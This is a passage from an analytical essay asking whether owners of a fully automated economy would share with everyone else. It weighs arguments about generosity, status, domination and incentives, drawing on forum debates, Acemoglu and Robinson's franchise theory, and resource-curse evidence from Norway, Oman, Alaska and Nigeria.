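Even a generous minimum might be a very unfair share. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply to Plan A published in July 2026, criticizes the scenario's epilogue, in which people receive claims to galaxies and may sell them, so those who are already rich can buy up everyone else's. It accepts that extra luxuries soon add little, since hardly anyone needs a thousandth bedroom, but argues that this is not obviously true of extra years of life. In the very long run, living and thinking use up energy that nobody can replace. A thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of this energy as one, so someone who owns one galaxy would be "permanently sentenced to die roughly 1000x sooner" than someone who owns a thousand.

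How bad this is depends on whether the billionth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth. Someone delighted with a billion years may not feel wronged by a neighbour's trillion, although they may feel differently when their own billion is nearly over. The objection also weakens the case for expecting generosity. If every year counts equally, owners always gain from having more, and an owner with enough for a trillion years would lose ten billion of them by giving away 1 per cent. Owners who care little about the distant future would hardly notice the loss, but the most patient ones, who may also be the richest, might refuse to give.

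The essay proposes two remedies that do not depend on generosity. One is to give everybody a share of space that they cannot sell, pledge or lease long-term, just as many countries forbid people to sell their organs. The essay cites Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse as a warning. Ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control within a decade. The other remedy is to distribute only the nearest resources now and leave the rest for later generations to allocate. Nobody owns the galaxies yet, so neither remedy takes anything from today's rich, but both would need rules strong enough to stop the rich from taking the galaxies for themselves.

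A second complaint is that the minimum may be too low. People in rich countries still die because they lack medicine or a home, although those countries are far wealthier than any society of 500 years ago. The essay predicts a milder version of this after AGI. Alexander's arithmetic is a good reply, because it shows that the minimum could be much higher. Giving everyone ten times today's average income would take 10 per cent of output after 100-fold growth and 0.001 per cent after million-fold growth, not counting the cost of land.

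### A gift that the giver can take back

People who live on gifts depend on the giver's continued goodwill. The giver might die, lose interest, or start attaching conditions. Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners want to keep cooperating with each other, and each insists that the others pay the rest of the population every year. That could last indefinitely, but a shock or a new bargain among the owners could end it, and the recipients would have no say. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

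A tax-funded income is more secure, though it also depends on a kind of bargain. Rich people pay their taxes partly because other taxpayers fund courts that punish anyone who doesn't. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country supports many people whose work has little market value, especially the old and the disabled, and they see no law of nature that would stop this from continuing. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that support must end once people stop being useful. But today's pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to grow old themselves, and under full automation there would be hardly any workers left to side with the people who need support.

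Recipients would be safer if they owned some of the machines. Trammell and Ho rank the proposals by how much control they give recipients. With a basic income, people have only their votes. A state investment fund adds some influence over companies, and shares held by individuals add more. For the most control, they imagine giving each person valuable equipment with an off switch, so that people could shut down production as strikers do now. Permanently transferring 1 per cent of the world's capital would cost the owners about as much as paying 1 per cent of output every year, but the owners could not stop the transfer whenever they liked.

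People might also escape dependence by investing. Alexander describes a period in which investments multiply a thousandfold in a year and everyone receives $50,000. A person who invested half would have $25 million a year later. This works only if small investors can earn the same returns as large ones and if owners continue to respect their property. *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to expect today's shares to buy moons and galaxies after a superintelligence arrives. If that is right, the $25,000 in shares is not safe either.

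### Owners who might stand in the way

One altruist can pay for everybody but may not be able to reach everybody. If each owner controlled a territory, the generous one would need the others' permission to send in food or let people leave. Most might agree, since they would lose nothing, and the altruist could offer payment to those who hesitated. But an owner who compares ratios would lose something they value, and one who wants obedience would lose subjects. A generous owner could also lose everything to a rival who had spent more on weapons. So although at least one owner would probably be kind enough to offer help, whether people could accept it depends on the least kind owner with power over them.

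Alexander's arithmetic still strongly supports the view that a guaranteed minimum would be affordable. After 100-fold growth, a few per cent of output would cover it even if land prices rose steeply. He argues only that his readers probably won't be poor. He calls coups by AI executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy "serious concerns", which is hard to reconcile with his "tiny shoreline", and urges readers to fight them. Someone could receive $1.6 million a year and still have no vote, no right to next year's payment and a tiny fraction of what the owners have.

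## The view that the powerful would keep others lower

Alexander argues that a little kindness among the owners would be enough, because a comfortable life for everyone else would cost them so little. Vladimir Slepnev, who posts on the forum LessWrong as cousin_it, disputed this in the comments on *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, a 2026 post about how far AI should defer to the people in charge of it. He had often seen the argument about giving away 1 per cent and thought it wrong, because "charity isn't the only nonzero urge that powerful people have". They also have an urge "to lord it over others", which he expects to show more than charity does where power is very unequal. He predicted that some people would end up in "nice charity zones" and many others in zones run by somebody less nice.

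Another commenter replied that the gift would take 0.0001 per cent of the owners' wealth, not 1 per cent. In answer, cousin_it asked whether the owners would also have a ".0002% wish to be your lord". The percentages are a joke, but growth does make domination cheap as well as kindness. If a millionth of a fortune can feed everyone, another millionth can probably buy enough guards and cameras to keep everyone obedient. We therefore can't infer that the owners will choose kindness just because it is cheap.

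The powerful might provide for people and still demand their submission. One commenter noted that slaves usually had quarters apart from their master's, and suggested that in an astronomically rich society the promised moon could be the equivalent of a backyard shed. Another imagined a custom under which young women formally offer themselves to a local "Robot Lord", who almost never accepts. Nobody need be poor in such a future, so someone who holds the domination view can accept everything Alexander says about a guaranteed minimum and still describe a society that most people would hate to live in.

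Nobody in the thread had good evidence of how common the urge is. The commenter with the 0.0001 per cent figure thinks most people have more empathy than sadism, since more of them give a little to charity than spit on homeless people for fun. This commenter would also agree to call Sunday "Samday" forever if an owner wanted flattery in return. Others replied that people who reach positions of power may not be like most people, and that people used to burn cats for entertainment. The commenters did not distinguish between domination and sadism, but someone can enjoy being obeyed without enjoying anyone's pain. Even if sadists are very rare, people who like giving orders may not be, and a contest for power presumably favours them.

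The historical cases do not clearly separate a desire to dominate from greed. In a later debate, cousin_it pointed to King Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, over whom he had far more power. The comparison is useful because it involves the same man, but greed explains his conduct at least as well as a taste for mastery, since he forced the Congolese to gather rubber and sold it. In the same debate, cousin_it's opponent added that Russian nobles seem to have exploited their serfs mainly for money, and that sadistic abuse was rarer. Owners of robots would not need forced labour, but they might still want land, as American settlers did when they drove out Native Americans whose labour they did not need. None of these cases shows how rulers treat subjects who can offer them only deference.

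Felons in today's United States are a slightly closer comparison. The post's author noted that the powerful don't need them and that they can't vote, yet the government pays for their food, housing and appeals. Another commenter answered that voters choose this leniency, partly out of sympathy and partly as insurance for themselves. If so, it is little evidence of how an owner who answers to no voters would behave.

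### What more goods would not change

A 2026 essay that calls post-scarcity "bullshit" reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is cruel. About $5,000 is enough to save a life, yet people who could pay it buy fancy clothes and cars instead. People also still work far more than the 15 hours a week that Keynes predicted for his grandchildren's generation. The essay attributes both facts to competition for money, power and status, and to the meaning people find in work. On this view, machines that make more goods would not reduce the competition, and they might remove work as a source of meaning.

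The essay lists physical space, health and longevity, status, security and energy as things that will never be abundant. Status and space fit Hirsch's idea of goods that growth cannot multiply, but health does not. Curing one person does not make the neighbours ill, and as one reader objected, keeping somebody healthy takes a steady amount of upkeep, not an ever-growing one. Security fits Hirsch's idea only in part, because a missile protects its owner by threatening others, while a vaccine protects people without making anyone else less safe.

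Another reader disputed the gloomy view of giving. During the Russian famine of 1921–23, American relief saved lives for around $300 each in today's money, and the eradication of smallpox probably cost less than $1,000 per life. Saving a life now costs $5,000 partly because people have already paid for many of the cheaper opportunities, and competition for status did not stop them. Still, opportunities to save a life for $5,000 remain, and most people who could take them don't.

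The essay is more convincing about how competition harms people who stay out of it. It describes someone content with a cabin in the woods while others race to upgrade their minds and bodies, until one of the winners acquires the cabin. Nobody wants the cabin's owner to be worse off. A reader extended the idea to "giga-billionaires" who compete to throw the most galaxies into black holes while other people starve. A contest like that can absorb any fortune, so the contestants would always want more.

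Even so, competing for status would seldom force the rich to let anyone starve. After million-fold growth, someone with a tenth of the world's wealth could keep everyone at today's average income by spending a hundred-thousandth of their fortune. They would fall in the ranking only if a rival's fortune were within a hundred-thousandth of their own. People's homes would be at greater risk than their food, because land is one of the things the rich would be competing for.

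### Rising, pushing down and having subordinates

People who want higher standing can raise themselves, push others down or collect subordinates. They might raise themselves by writing a better symphony or building a taller tower. The people they overtake lose only their place in the ranking, unless the tower uses up land or energy that others needed. Owners who compete only by raising themselves have no reason to oppose a guaranteed minimum.

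People can also create the same gap by making others worse off. In some experiments, people pay to destroy other people's money. Outside the laboratory, people often do this through rules about what those of lower rank may have. A proclamation by Elizabeth I in 1574 reserved purple silk for the royal family, with a few exceptions for the highest nobles. Such laws had several purposes, including limiting imports, but one was to stop merchants from dressing like lords once they could afford to. This precedent is a reason to doubt that abundance would end differences in rank. While luxuries are expensive, most people can't buy them, so the rich don't need rules to set themselves apart. If machines made every luxury cheap, owners who missed the distinction could try to restore it by law.

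An owner who wants subordinates needs other people to be alive, present and probably well fed, but lower in status. Thorstein Veblen, an American economist, gave the classic account of why the rich want such people around. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) he argued that wealth earns esteem only when its holder displays it, and that waste is the most convincing display because poorer people cannot afford to copy it. He compared a hand-made silver spoon costing ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminium one that costs ten to twenty cents and may work just as well. People admire the silver spoon's beauty, but he thought much of their pleasure came from its expense.

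Veblen thought servants worked in the same way. A footman's main use was to show that his master could afford to keep a healthy man who did no productive work, which Veblen called vicarious leisure. A robot footman would not show status because every household could have one. By Veblen's reasoning, a human footman would be an excellent status symbol, because a robot could do all his tasks better and paying him would be almost pure waste.

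He was writing satire as much as economics, and he offered few measurements. Middle-class families in rich countries gave up their servants during the twentieth century without any obvious loss of self-respect, but they did so as servants became expensive and appliances became cheap. Under full automation, people with no other work might be very cheap to hire. Each servant would then be weaker evidence of wealth, so a rich person who wanted to impress others might need a great many.

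### An income from exclusivity

The same taste for human work could benefit people without capital. Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that it could keep labour a substantial part of the economy even if machines could replicate what people make. His first example is Starbucks, which automated more and more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. As people get richer, he expects them to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value lies in the person providing the service, such as a teacher, nurse, therapist, live performer or bespoke tailor. He cites a finding by Diego Comin and two colleagues that rising incomes explain over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services, while changing prices explain only about a quarter.

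Imas thinks relational goods will be scarce because part of their appeal is that others go without. He and Kristof Madarasz tested this by telling some subjects that a random group of people would have no chance to get a product. This roughly doubled what the subjects were willing to pay for it. The product was identical, the subjects were anonymous, so they could not show off, and random exclusion was not a sign of quality. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of a human-made print but only 21 per cent to that of an AI-generated one. Bidders seemed to feel that anything made with AI could always be made again.

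These results are some of the better evidence for the domination view, since the subjects paid more for an object because other people couldn't have it. They also suggest that the wish to own what others can't may be harmless. The losers went without one product or print, and an owner who gets this pleasure from unique paintings doesn't need to deny anyone food or a home. Experiments with small purchases can't show whether the pleasure grows with how much others lack.

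Trammell objected in the comments that although the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, performers' share of spending is still about zero. People kept inventing other things to buy. For the same reason, he argues, we can learn little from the habits of today's billionaires about how a future society with the same wealth and many new products would spend. Imas says that labour's present share may well shrink.

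Trammell's history is a good reason to expect only a small share of spending to go to human work, but a small share might be enough. If the economy grew 100-fold and 1 per cent of spending went to human work, that 1 per cent would equal the whole of today's output. Today's wages are about 60 per cent of output, so with the same number of workers, average pay would be about 1.7 times what it is now. Alexander hoped the owners would give away the same 1 per cent. But if only 0.1 per cent of spending went to human work, average pay would be about a sixth of today's, and neither argument rules that out.

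Whether this would be a career or a servant's position depends on what the workers could refuse. Imas concedes that a tailor or a teacher "may still be selling relational labor to capital". A tailor with a hundred customers can turn away a rude one, but a footman with one possible employer and no other income has to put up with whatever the employer enjoys. Nearly 50 million Americans work in education, care, hospitality and similar services, and most serve people roughly as well off as themselves. If owners had nearly all the income, much of the demand for these services would have to start with their spending, and the jobs would shift towards work that flatters them.

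This gives owners a reason, apart from its cost, to oppose a guaranteed minimum income. People who are sure of a good income don't need to defer to anyone, so an owner would have to pay them far more to work as servants, and some would refuse at any price.

### Whom the owners would compare themselves with

Most of the status motive gives an owner no reason to keep others lower. Someone who only wants to be first is already first, and a guaranteed minimum doesn't change that, as the earlier numerical example showed. Only owners who care about the ratio between their wealth and other people's lose by a minimum, and even they may not be comparing themselves with the poor. Veblen observed that each class envies and imitates the one just above it, but "rarely compares itself with those below". On that account, an owner with a million galaxies worries about the neighbour with two million and hardly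 cares whether ten billion people on Earth have one unit each or a thousand.

Owners' attention is limited too. If a thousand owners each kept a court of 10,000 people, far more than anyone could know by name, they would employ ten million people, or 0.1 per cent of a population of ten billion. A taste for personal service could make life degrading for those people, but it would give the owners no motive to keep the other 99.9 per cent poor.

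Rulers who neglect people aren't necessarily being kind to them, and they can enjoy their position in ways other than keeping a court, such as putting up statues, naming cities after themselves and imposing a religion. Owners might also compete over who has the most subjects, as medieval lords competed for land and the peasants on it. This competition would force owners to treat people well if people could move freely, but otherwise it would give each owner a reason to stop subjects from leaving.

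Generosity can raise a person's standing, so even an owner with no kindness might feed the world. Andrew Carnegie, a steel magnate who broke a strike at his own mill, is now better known in many towns for the library he funded. Veblen listed presents and feasts as ways to display wealth, and mentioned the potlatch, a ceremony of Indigenous peoples on the Pacific coast of North America at which hosts gained prestige by giving property away. One of the more hopeful writers in this debate supposes that most people would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy.

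The desire to impress other owners may not be a reliable motive for sharing. If gifts impress people because they are costly, as Veblen's argument implies, feeding everyone for a millionth of a fortune would not impress other owners much. Owners might instead compete to give something grander and less useful. Veblen complained that some of the money left for orphanages was spent on expensive stone for the front of the building.

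The other difficulty is that a gift can lower the status of the person who receives it. At some potlatches, a host shamed a rival with presents too lavish to return. People who could never repay an owner would be in that position permanently, and the owner might prefer that. If owners can gain status by giving, a guaranteed minimum is more likely, but they also have a reason to present it as a favour rather than a right.

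### Cruel owners and separate ladders

Even if most owners were indifferent or harmlessly vain, a few might be cruel. A large number of owners helps Alexander's case, but it also makes it more likely that some would be cruel. If a hundred owners each controlled a territory of a hundred million people, and one owner in twenty were cruel, 500 million people would live under cruel owners, who could keep generous owners out of their territories.

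With a single ruler, everyone's fate depends on one person's character. The same hopeful writer guesses that the person who ends up controlling superintelligent AI has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of being truly horrible, which is not very reassuring coming from an optimist. Another commenter in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* mentions Robespierre, who had argued against the death penalty about two years before the Terror. A ruler's earlier opinions may therefore not help us much in estimating that chance.

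People who live under indifferent owners have better prospects because they don't have to join the owners' contest. A reader of the essay against post-scarcity replied that for most of history people found their standing among family, friends and neighbours, and that measuring oneself against the whole world is a recent habit. Somebody can be the best cook in the village or the most trusted member of a choir with no share of the galaxies. Nozick similarly hoped for many scales of value. If the scales stay separate, the owners can be far ahead on theirs without lowering anyone's standing on the others.

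Keeping status contests separate requires that people remain free to decide whom they admire, and a powerful person can interfere with that. The emperor Nero entered the chariot race at the Olympic Games in AD 67, fell from his chariot and failed to finish, but still received the victor's crown. In communist Romania, Elena Ceaușescu, the dictator's wife, collected scientific honours for other people's work in chemistry. Both already had nearly everything, yet they still wanted to come first in other people's fields. Their behaviour gives reason to doubt that people at the top will be content with their own contest.

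Honours taken by force may not bring much real esteem. The Greeks left Nero's games out of their official records, but only after he died. An owner who commanded the machines could also control what people read and which clubs could meet, and with good enough medicine might do so for a very long time.

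## The view that incentives would override good intentions

Alexander expects some owners to be kind enough to support everyone, while cousin_it expects many to enjoy lording it over others. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that owners' feelings matter less than whether they need other people. It claims that governments and companies look after people mainly because people are useful to them, and would stop once machines were more useful. This would not require cruelty, since an official who cut a school budget because graduates no longer paid much tax might still regret it.

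### From useful to dispensable

Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations take care of ordinary people. People bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and they affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening revolt. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools, good roads and honest courts because they raise what its citizens earn. Companies also take care of workers who are hard to replace. Silicon Valley firms, for example, have provided programmers with meals and laundry to keep them from leaving for rivals.

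Automation removes the financial reason to invest in people. If AI does a job better for less, companies stop hiring people to do it, and governments collect taxes from AI companies instead of workers. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine suggest watching this figure, because a large rise would mean that governments were becoming less dependent on their people. They apply the same reasoning to jobs that seem safe, such as teaching. Parents may always want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated adults has little reason to pay for them.

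*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that states rely on citizens to staff the army, the police and the courts, and that machines could take over those jobs too.

Competition could then push even well-meaning leaders to neglect their people. A state that taxes AI to support its people has less to spend on computers and power stations than a rival that does not. Drago and Laine conclude that most people would at best depend on charity. In reply to the common objection that companies need customers, they argue that owners could sell land, energy and robots to each other and use the output for whatever they wanted, such as a colony on Mars.

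Like Trammell and Patel, Drago and Laine expect self-made fortunes to end. Today a rich investor has to find and win over talented people, who are rare and hard to recognise. Under full automation, anyone with enough money could run more copies of a brilliant AI instead. Drago and Laine imagine a future in which people explain somebody's power by saying that an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

The LessWrong discussion *Sense making about extreme power concentration* tries to separate incentives from character. Suppose a company invents microscopic robots that could conquer the world. If the robots work unaided, the company gains by taking over and getting rid of everyone else. If they need human managers, the company grows stronger by recruiting people, who can demand a share. Its leaders may be equally selfish in both cases. One participant asks whether the leaders might force people to manage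 the robots, and answers that free workers are better motivated and need less watching. That is often true, but slave owners made large profits for centuries, so being needed does not guarantee good treatment.

### Strikes, riots and convenient beliefs

*The benevolence of the butcher*, another LessWrong post, takes its title from Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. It argues that owners have always needed workers because machines have so far multiplied what a worker can do but produced nothing without one. The post imagines 10,000 people who own all the AI and robots, trade with one another and leave everybody else to fend for themselves. Strikes would be pointless because nobody would want the labour, and riots would fail because robot soldiers, unlike human ones, would never hesitate to shoot or turn against their owners.

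The other eight billion people would not become poorer just from being left alone, since they could go on farming, building and trading among themselves. But they would suffer if the owners wanted the land, energy and minerals everyone else depends on, and could outbid or evict them. That seems likely, because machines need all three.

Owners who began by sharing might also change their minds. A participant in the LessWrong discussion thinks that beliefs can resist material incentives for a while, but that after some years or decades of a basic income, people would ask why they were supporting "useless parasites". They point out that Europeans had largely turned against enslaving fellow Christians, yet found religious reasons to enslave Africans once American plantations needed labour. The decline could be gradual, with the basic income buying a little less each year, people without hope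 having fewer children, and any violent protest giving the owners an excuse for repression.

The slave trade shows how readily people justify what profits them. But planters gained a great deal from slavery, whereas after million-fold growth the owners of an automated economy would gain almost nothing by stopping the payments. People's beliefs have also changed in ways that went against their financial interests. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, it paid the slave owners 20 million pounds, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending.

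### Why elites let poor people vote

In the nineteenth century, the rulers of several European countries gave poor people the vote, even though the rulers could expect to pay higher taxes as a result. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so because they feared revolution. Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, said in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1832 Reform Act raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. After riots in Hyde Park, a second reform in 1867 increased the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and a third in 1884 doubled it. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901.

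Paying off the poor would have been cheaper for elites than sharing power with them, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have trusted a promise to keep paying. An elite can pay an angry crowd today and stop once the crowd goes home. The vote lets poor people set the taxes themselves in later years.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) set out a simple version of the theory when it awarded the two economists a share of the Nobel prize. Workers can earn *A* in the formal economy or a smaller amount, *B*, informally, where the elite finds it harder to tax them. An elite that holds power will take everything it can from formal earnings, so workers go informal, lose a fraction *θ* and keep (1 − *θ*)*B*. A revolution always succeeds but destroys part of the economy, leaving a fraction *μ*, so workers revolt if

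$$\mu > (1-\theta)\frac{B}{A}$$

For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 60 and *θ* is one half, workers keep 30 under the elite, so they gain from any revolution that leaves more than 30 per cent of the economy intact. An elite that expects a revolution will give workers the vote, because democracy leaves it with more than a revolution would. If a revolution would destroy more than 70 per cent of the economy, the elite can safely keep power and go on taking what it can.

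Loyal robot armies would push *μ* towards zero and remove the elite's reason to concede anything. But we cannot use the model to predict whether the elite would then let people starve, because it assumes that everyone cares only about their own consumption. This assumption leaves out the goodwill that Alexander's argument depends on.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's original version, the threat of revolution comes and goes. If it is rare, the poor do not believe promises of future payments, so the elite has to give them the vote. If it is frequent, the elite can keep power and pay them instead, because everyone knows that the poor could soon threaten it again. This may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state in the 1880s but no real democracy until 1919. By the same logic, if workers facing automation have their last chance to threaten anyone, a promised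 basic income is worth little to them, and they should ask for a share of control.

Historical data partly support the theory. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether revolutions abroad frightened governments into reform. Using 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938, they found that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions nearby, with some evidence that war had a similar effect. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the Swing riots, in which English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that were taking their winter work. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 constituencies and found that nearby riots moved voters towards politicians who favoured reform. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring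 democratisation*, report similar effects in Africa.

Fear was not the only motive. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied how members of parliament voted on reform on 22 March 1831. They found that peaceful campaigning and the members' own political advantage both influenced the vote, while violence had some influence in towns and none in the countryside. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a review that found conflict between rich and poor played a part in just over half of about 60 moves to democracy between 1980 and 2000. It also discusses the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who found that mass mobilisation preceded at least 75 per cent of 270 democratic openings since 1800, but that only a third fitted the idea of a deliberate concession. In most of the others, he thinks, the rulers made mistakes. The Academy objects that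 he defined "mistakes" very broadly and ruled out every case in which one authoritarian group had first replaced another, nearly half the sample.

Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women got the vote mainly because of changing values rather than fear. They think values could decide the matter because women's votes did not threaten to redistribute much from rich to poor. Alexander could apply the same reasoning to a guaranteed minimum, but it gives less hope for equal shares or public control of the machines.

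The vote also did not reliably bring redistribution. Aidt's *Democratization and the Size of Government* found that Western European governments spent more per person after extending the vote between 1820 and 1913. The pattern for taxes was less clear, varied considerably between countries, and may not be causal.

### Whether oil makes rulers neglect their people

Drago and Laine's main comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil instead of taxing their people's work. AI could put every government in that position. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe hundreds of books and articles that link oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. The most influential is a 2001 article by the political scientist Michael Ross, with nearly 4,000 citations. Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and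 found that those relying on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, pays for police and soldiers, and brings wealth without the education and industrial jobs that lead people to demand rights.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over the long run, before and after each came to rely on resources, and found no general tendency towards dictatorship. In a later book, described in MUSE Initiative's *Explaining why the economies of many autocracies rely on natural resources*, Menaldo argues that bad government leads countries to rely on oil, rather than the reverse, because pumping oil is easier than governing well enough for other industries to grow. Ross and a colleague replied that the harm appears only after the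 1970s, when governments took control of oil profits that had previously gone to foreign companies.

Economists have a similar dispute about whether natural resources slow growth. *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* argues that the usual measure of resource wealth actually measures dependence on resources, which is partly a result of bad institutions. After accounting for this, it finds that dependence has no effect on growth and that having more resources helps. Daw (2025), in *Natural resources and development*, still sees no consensus in the statistical work.

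If Ross is right, money from AI could itself make a government less accountable, whereas if Haber and Menaldo are right, the government a country starts with matters more, so people in Denmark would have less to fear than people in Equatorial Guinea. Either way, it is safer to limit rulers' powers before the money arrives. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, reaches that conclusion with a formal model in which leaders who were unconstrained before they relied on resource income have little reason to accept limits afterwards.

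### Similar oil wealth, different treatment

Rulers with the same income can treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for a tax on AI use, wrongly claims that most people in Oman live in abject poverty.

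Eibl and Hertog think that rulers of oil states share when they fear for their survival. Oman's sultan took power during a rebellion in the south that lasted until the mid-1970s. Equatorial Guinea's president could apparently rely on repression.

The next table compares Norway, Oman, Alaska and Nigeria. The oil figures are rough estimates based on recent production and population. They exclude gas, which would about double Norway's figure.

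| Place | Barrels of oil per person each year | How people benefit | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | about 120 | Public services and a state investment fund | People abroad, apart from foreign aid |
| Oman | about 120 per citizen, 70 per resident | Public services and government jobs | Foreign workers, about two fifths of residents |
| Alaska | about 200 | Yearly cash dividend and no state income tax | Recent arrivals and some prisoners |
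| Nigeria | 2 or 3 | Government budgets and, until 2023, subsidised petrol | Most poor people |

At $75 a barrel, Norway's oil is worth about $9,000 per person a year before costs and Nigeria's less than $200, so equal sharing would not have made Nigerians rich. Their governments still did badly with what they had. The economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian calculated in 2003 that oil revenue rose from $33 per person in 1965 to $325 in 2000, while the share of people living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36 per cent in 1970 to nearly 70 per cent. Nigeria is good evidence that rulers can waste or steal a modest windfall, but not of what they would do with enough for everyone.

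Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a dividend from its oil fund each year since 1982. The payment reached $3,284 in 2022 and was $1,000 in 2025. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court later ruled that the legislature could decide the amount each year. So a popular payment can shrink even when the recipients vote. But Alaska is a poor test of how an unchecked owner would behave, because Alaskans live under the United States constitution.

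The Gulf monarchies offer the best evidence on whether people are treated well because they are useful. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, and they do almost all the work in private companies. Citizens receive free health care and education and can usually expect a well-paid government job. The economy could not do without the foreigners, but they have almost no chance of becoming citizens and may have to leave when their jobs end. If rulers rewarded people for what they produced, they would treat the foreigners better than the citizens.

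Rulers in the Gulf seem to care more about who belongs to the nation and who could cause trouble than about who is productive. An employer can send home a foreign worker who protests and hire another, while an angry citizen stays in the country and may have powerful relatives. The Gulf is therefore evidence against Drago and Laine's claim that people need to be productive to be looked after, but it fits their claim that people need to be able to threaten those in power.

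Norway has also shared with people who neither work for it nor threaten it. It spends about 1 per cent of its national income on foreign aid. Some of this may serve its diplomacy, but much of it goes to countries that could never harm Norway. This is roughly the proportion that Alexander's argument requires after 100-fold growth, though few other rich countries come close to it.

### One rich democracy that found a great deal of oil

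Norway's oil fund held $1.7 trillion in 2025, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, or around $9,000 per person. In the LessWrong discussion, somebody uses Norway to argue that rich democracies survive resource wealth, and gives the success rate as "100% (1/1)", while acknowledging that this is only one case. Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Australia also had oil, gas or minerals, but these made up a smaller part of their economies. Even if only one in five democracies like Norway survived, a single case would have a one in five chance of success.

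A broader study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, gives the argument more support. It found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine also quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway. When it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, reliable courts and critical newspapers.

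Even Norway is a long way from full automation. Oil and gas provide up to a quarter of its national income, according to Accuracy in Academia, a conservative American group. Drago and Laine put their share of government revenue at about 30 per cent. The rest of the national income comes mostly from the work of people who would stop paying taxes if they stopped working. Under full automation, nearly all income would come from machines.

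Norway's oil is also easier to tax than AI would be. The fields lie under its own waters and cannot move, so the state can take 78 per cent of the profits. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects AI companies to shift their profits to tax havens, and countries to cut taxes to compete for them. Because governments would lose income tax just as more people needed support, he thinks they would have to make a deal with the companies, which could then influence what public money pays for.

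### Could rich democracies afford to stay generous?

The person who gave Norway's success rate as one out of one thinks that if oil income grew to 95 per cent of Norway's economy, the country would remain a democracy and share enough for its poorest tenth to live better than the richest tenth of any major Western country does today. That is believable for a country whose voters control the state when the money arrives. Drago and Laine agree that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, but they think few countries have them, and note that 2024 was the nineteenth consecutive year of declining freedom worldwide.

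Growth would make generosity cheaper, as Alexander's arithmetic showed. Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. They are right about greed, but an example suggests that competition need not force a state to abandon its people. Suppose two rival states start with the same number of machines, which double every year, and one state also spends a fixed amount on its population each year, equal to 10 per cent of its machines' first-year output. After one year it has 1.9 times its original stock of machines and its rival has twice. After two years the figures are 3.7 and 4. The percentage gap keeps widening but never exceeds 10 per cent. If the generous state waited until its economy was ten times larger before making the same payments, it would never be more than 1 per cent behind.

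A state would be unlikely to lose to a rival only because it had fed its people, although a 10 per cent difference might decide a war between evenly matched states, and people also take up land that rivals would cover with machines. If leaders did stop paying to support people, they would be more likely to do so because they wanted to and nobody could prevent it than because competition forced them to.

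### Rulers who need no soldiers

These histories show that rulers who hardly need their people's labour do not always neglect them, but none can show what rulers do when they need no human help at all. The sultan of Oman needed loyal troops. Equatorial Guinea's president relied for years on Moroccan guards, so he still depended on people, though less on his own. Human soldiers can refuse orders or change sides. The Romanian army changed sides in December 1989, less than a week after troops had first fired on protesters, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power the same day.

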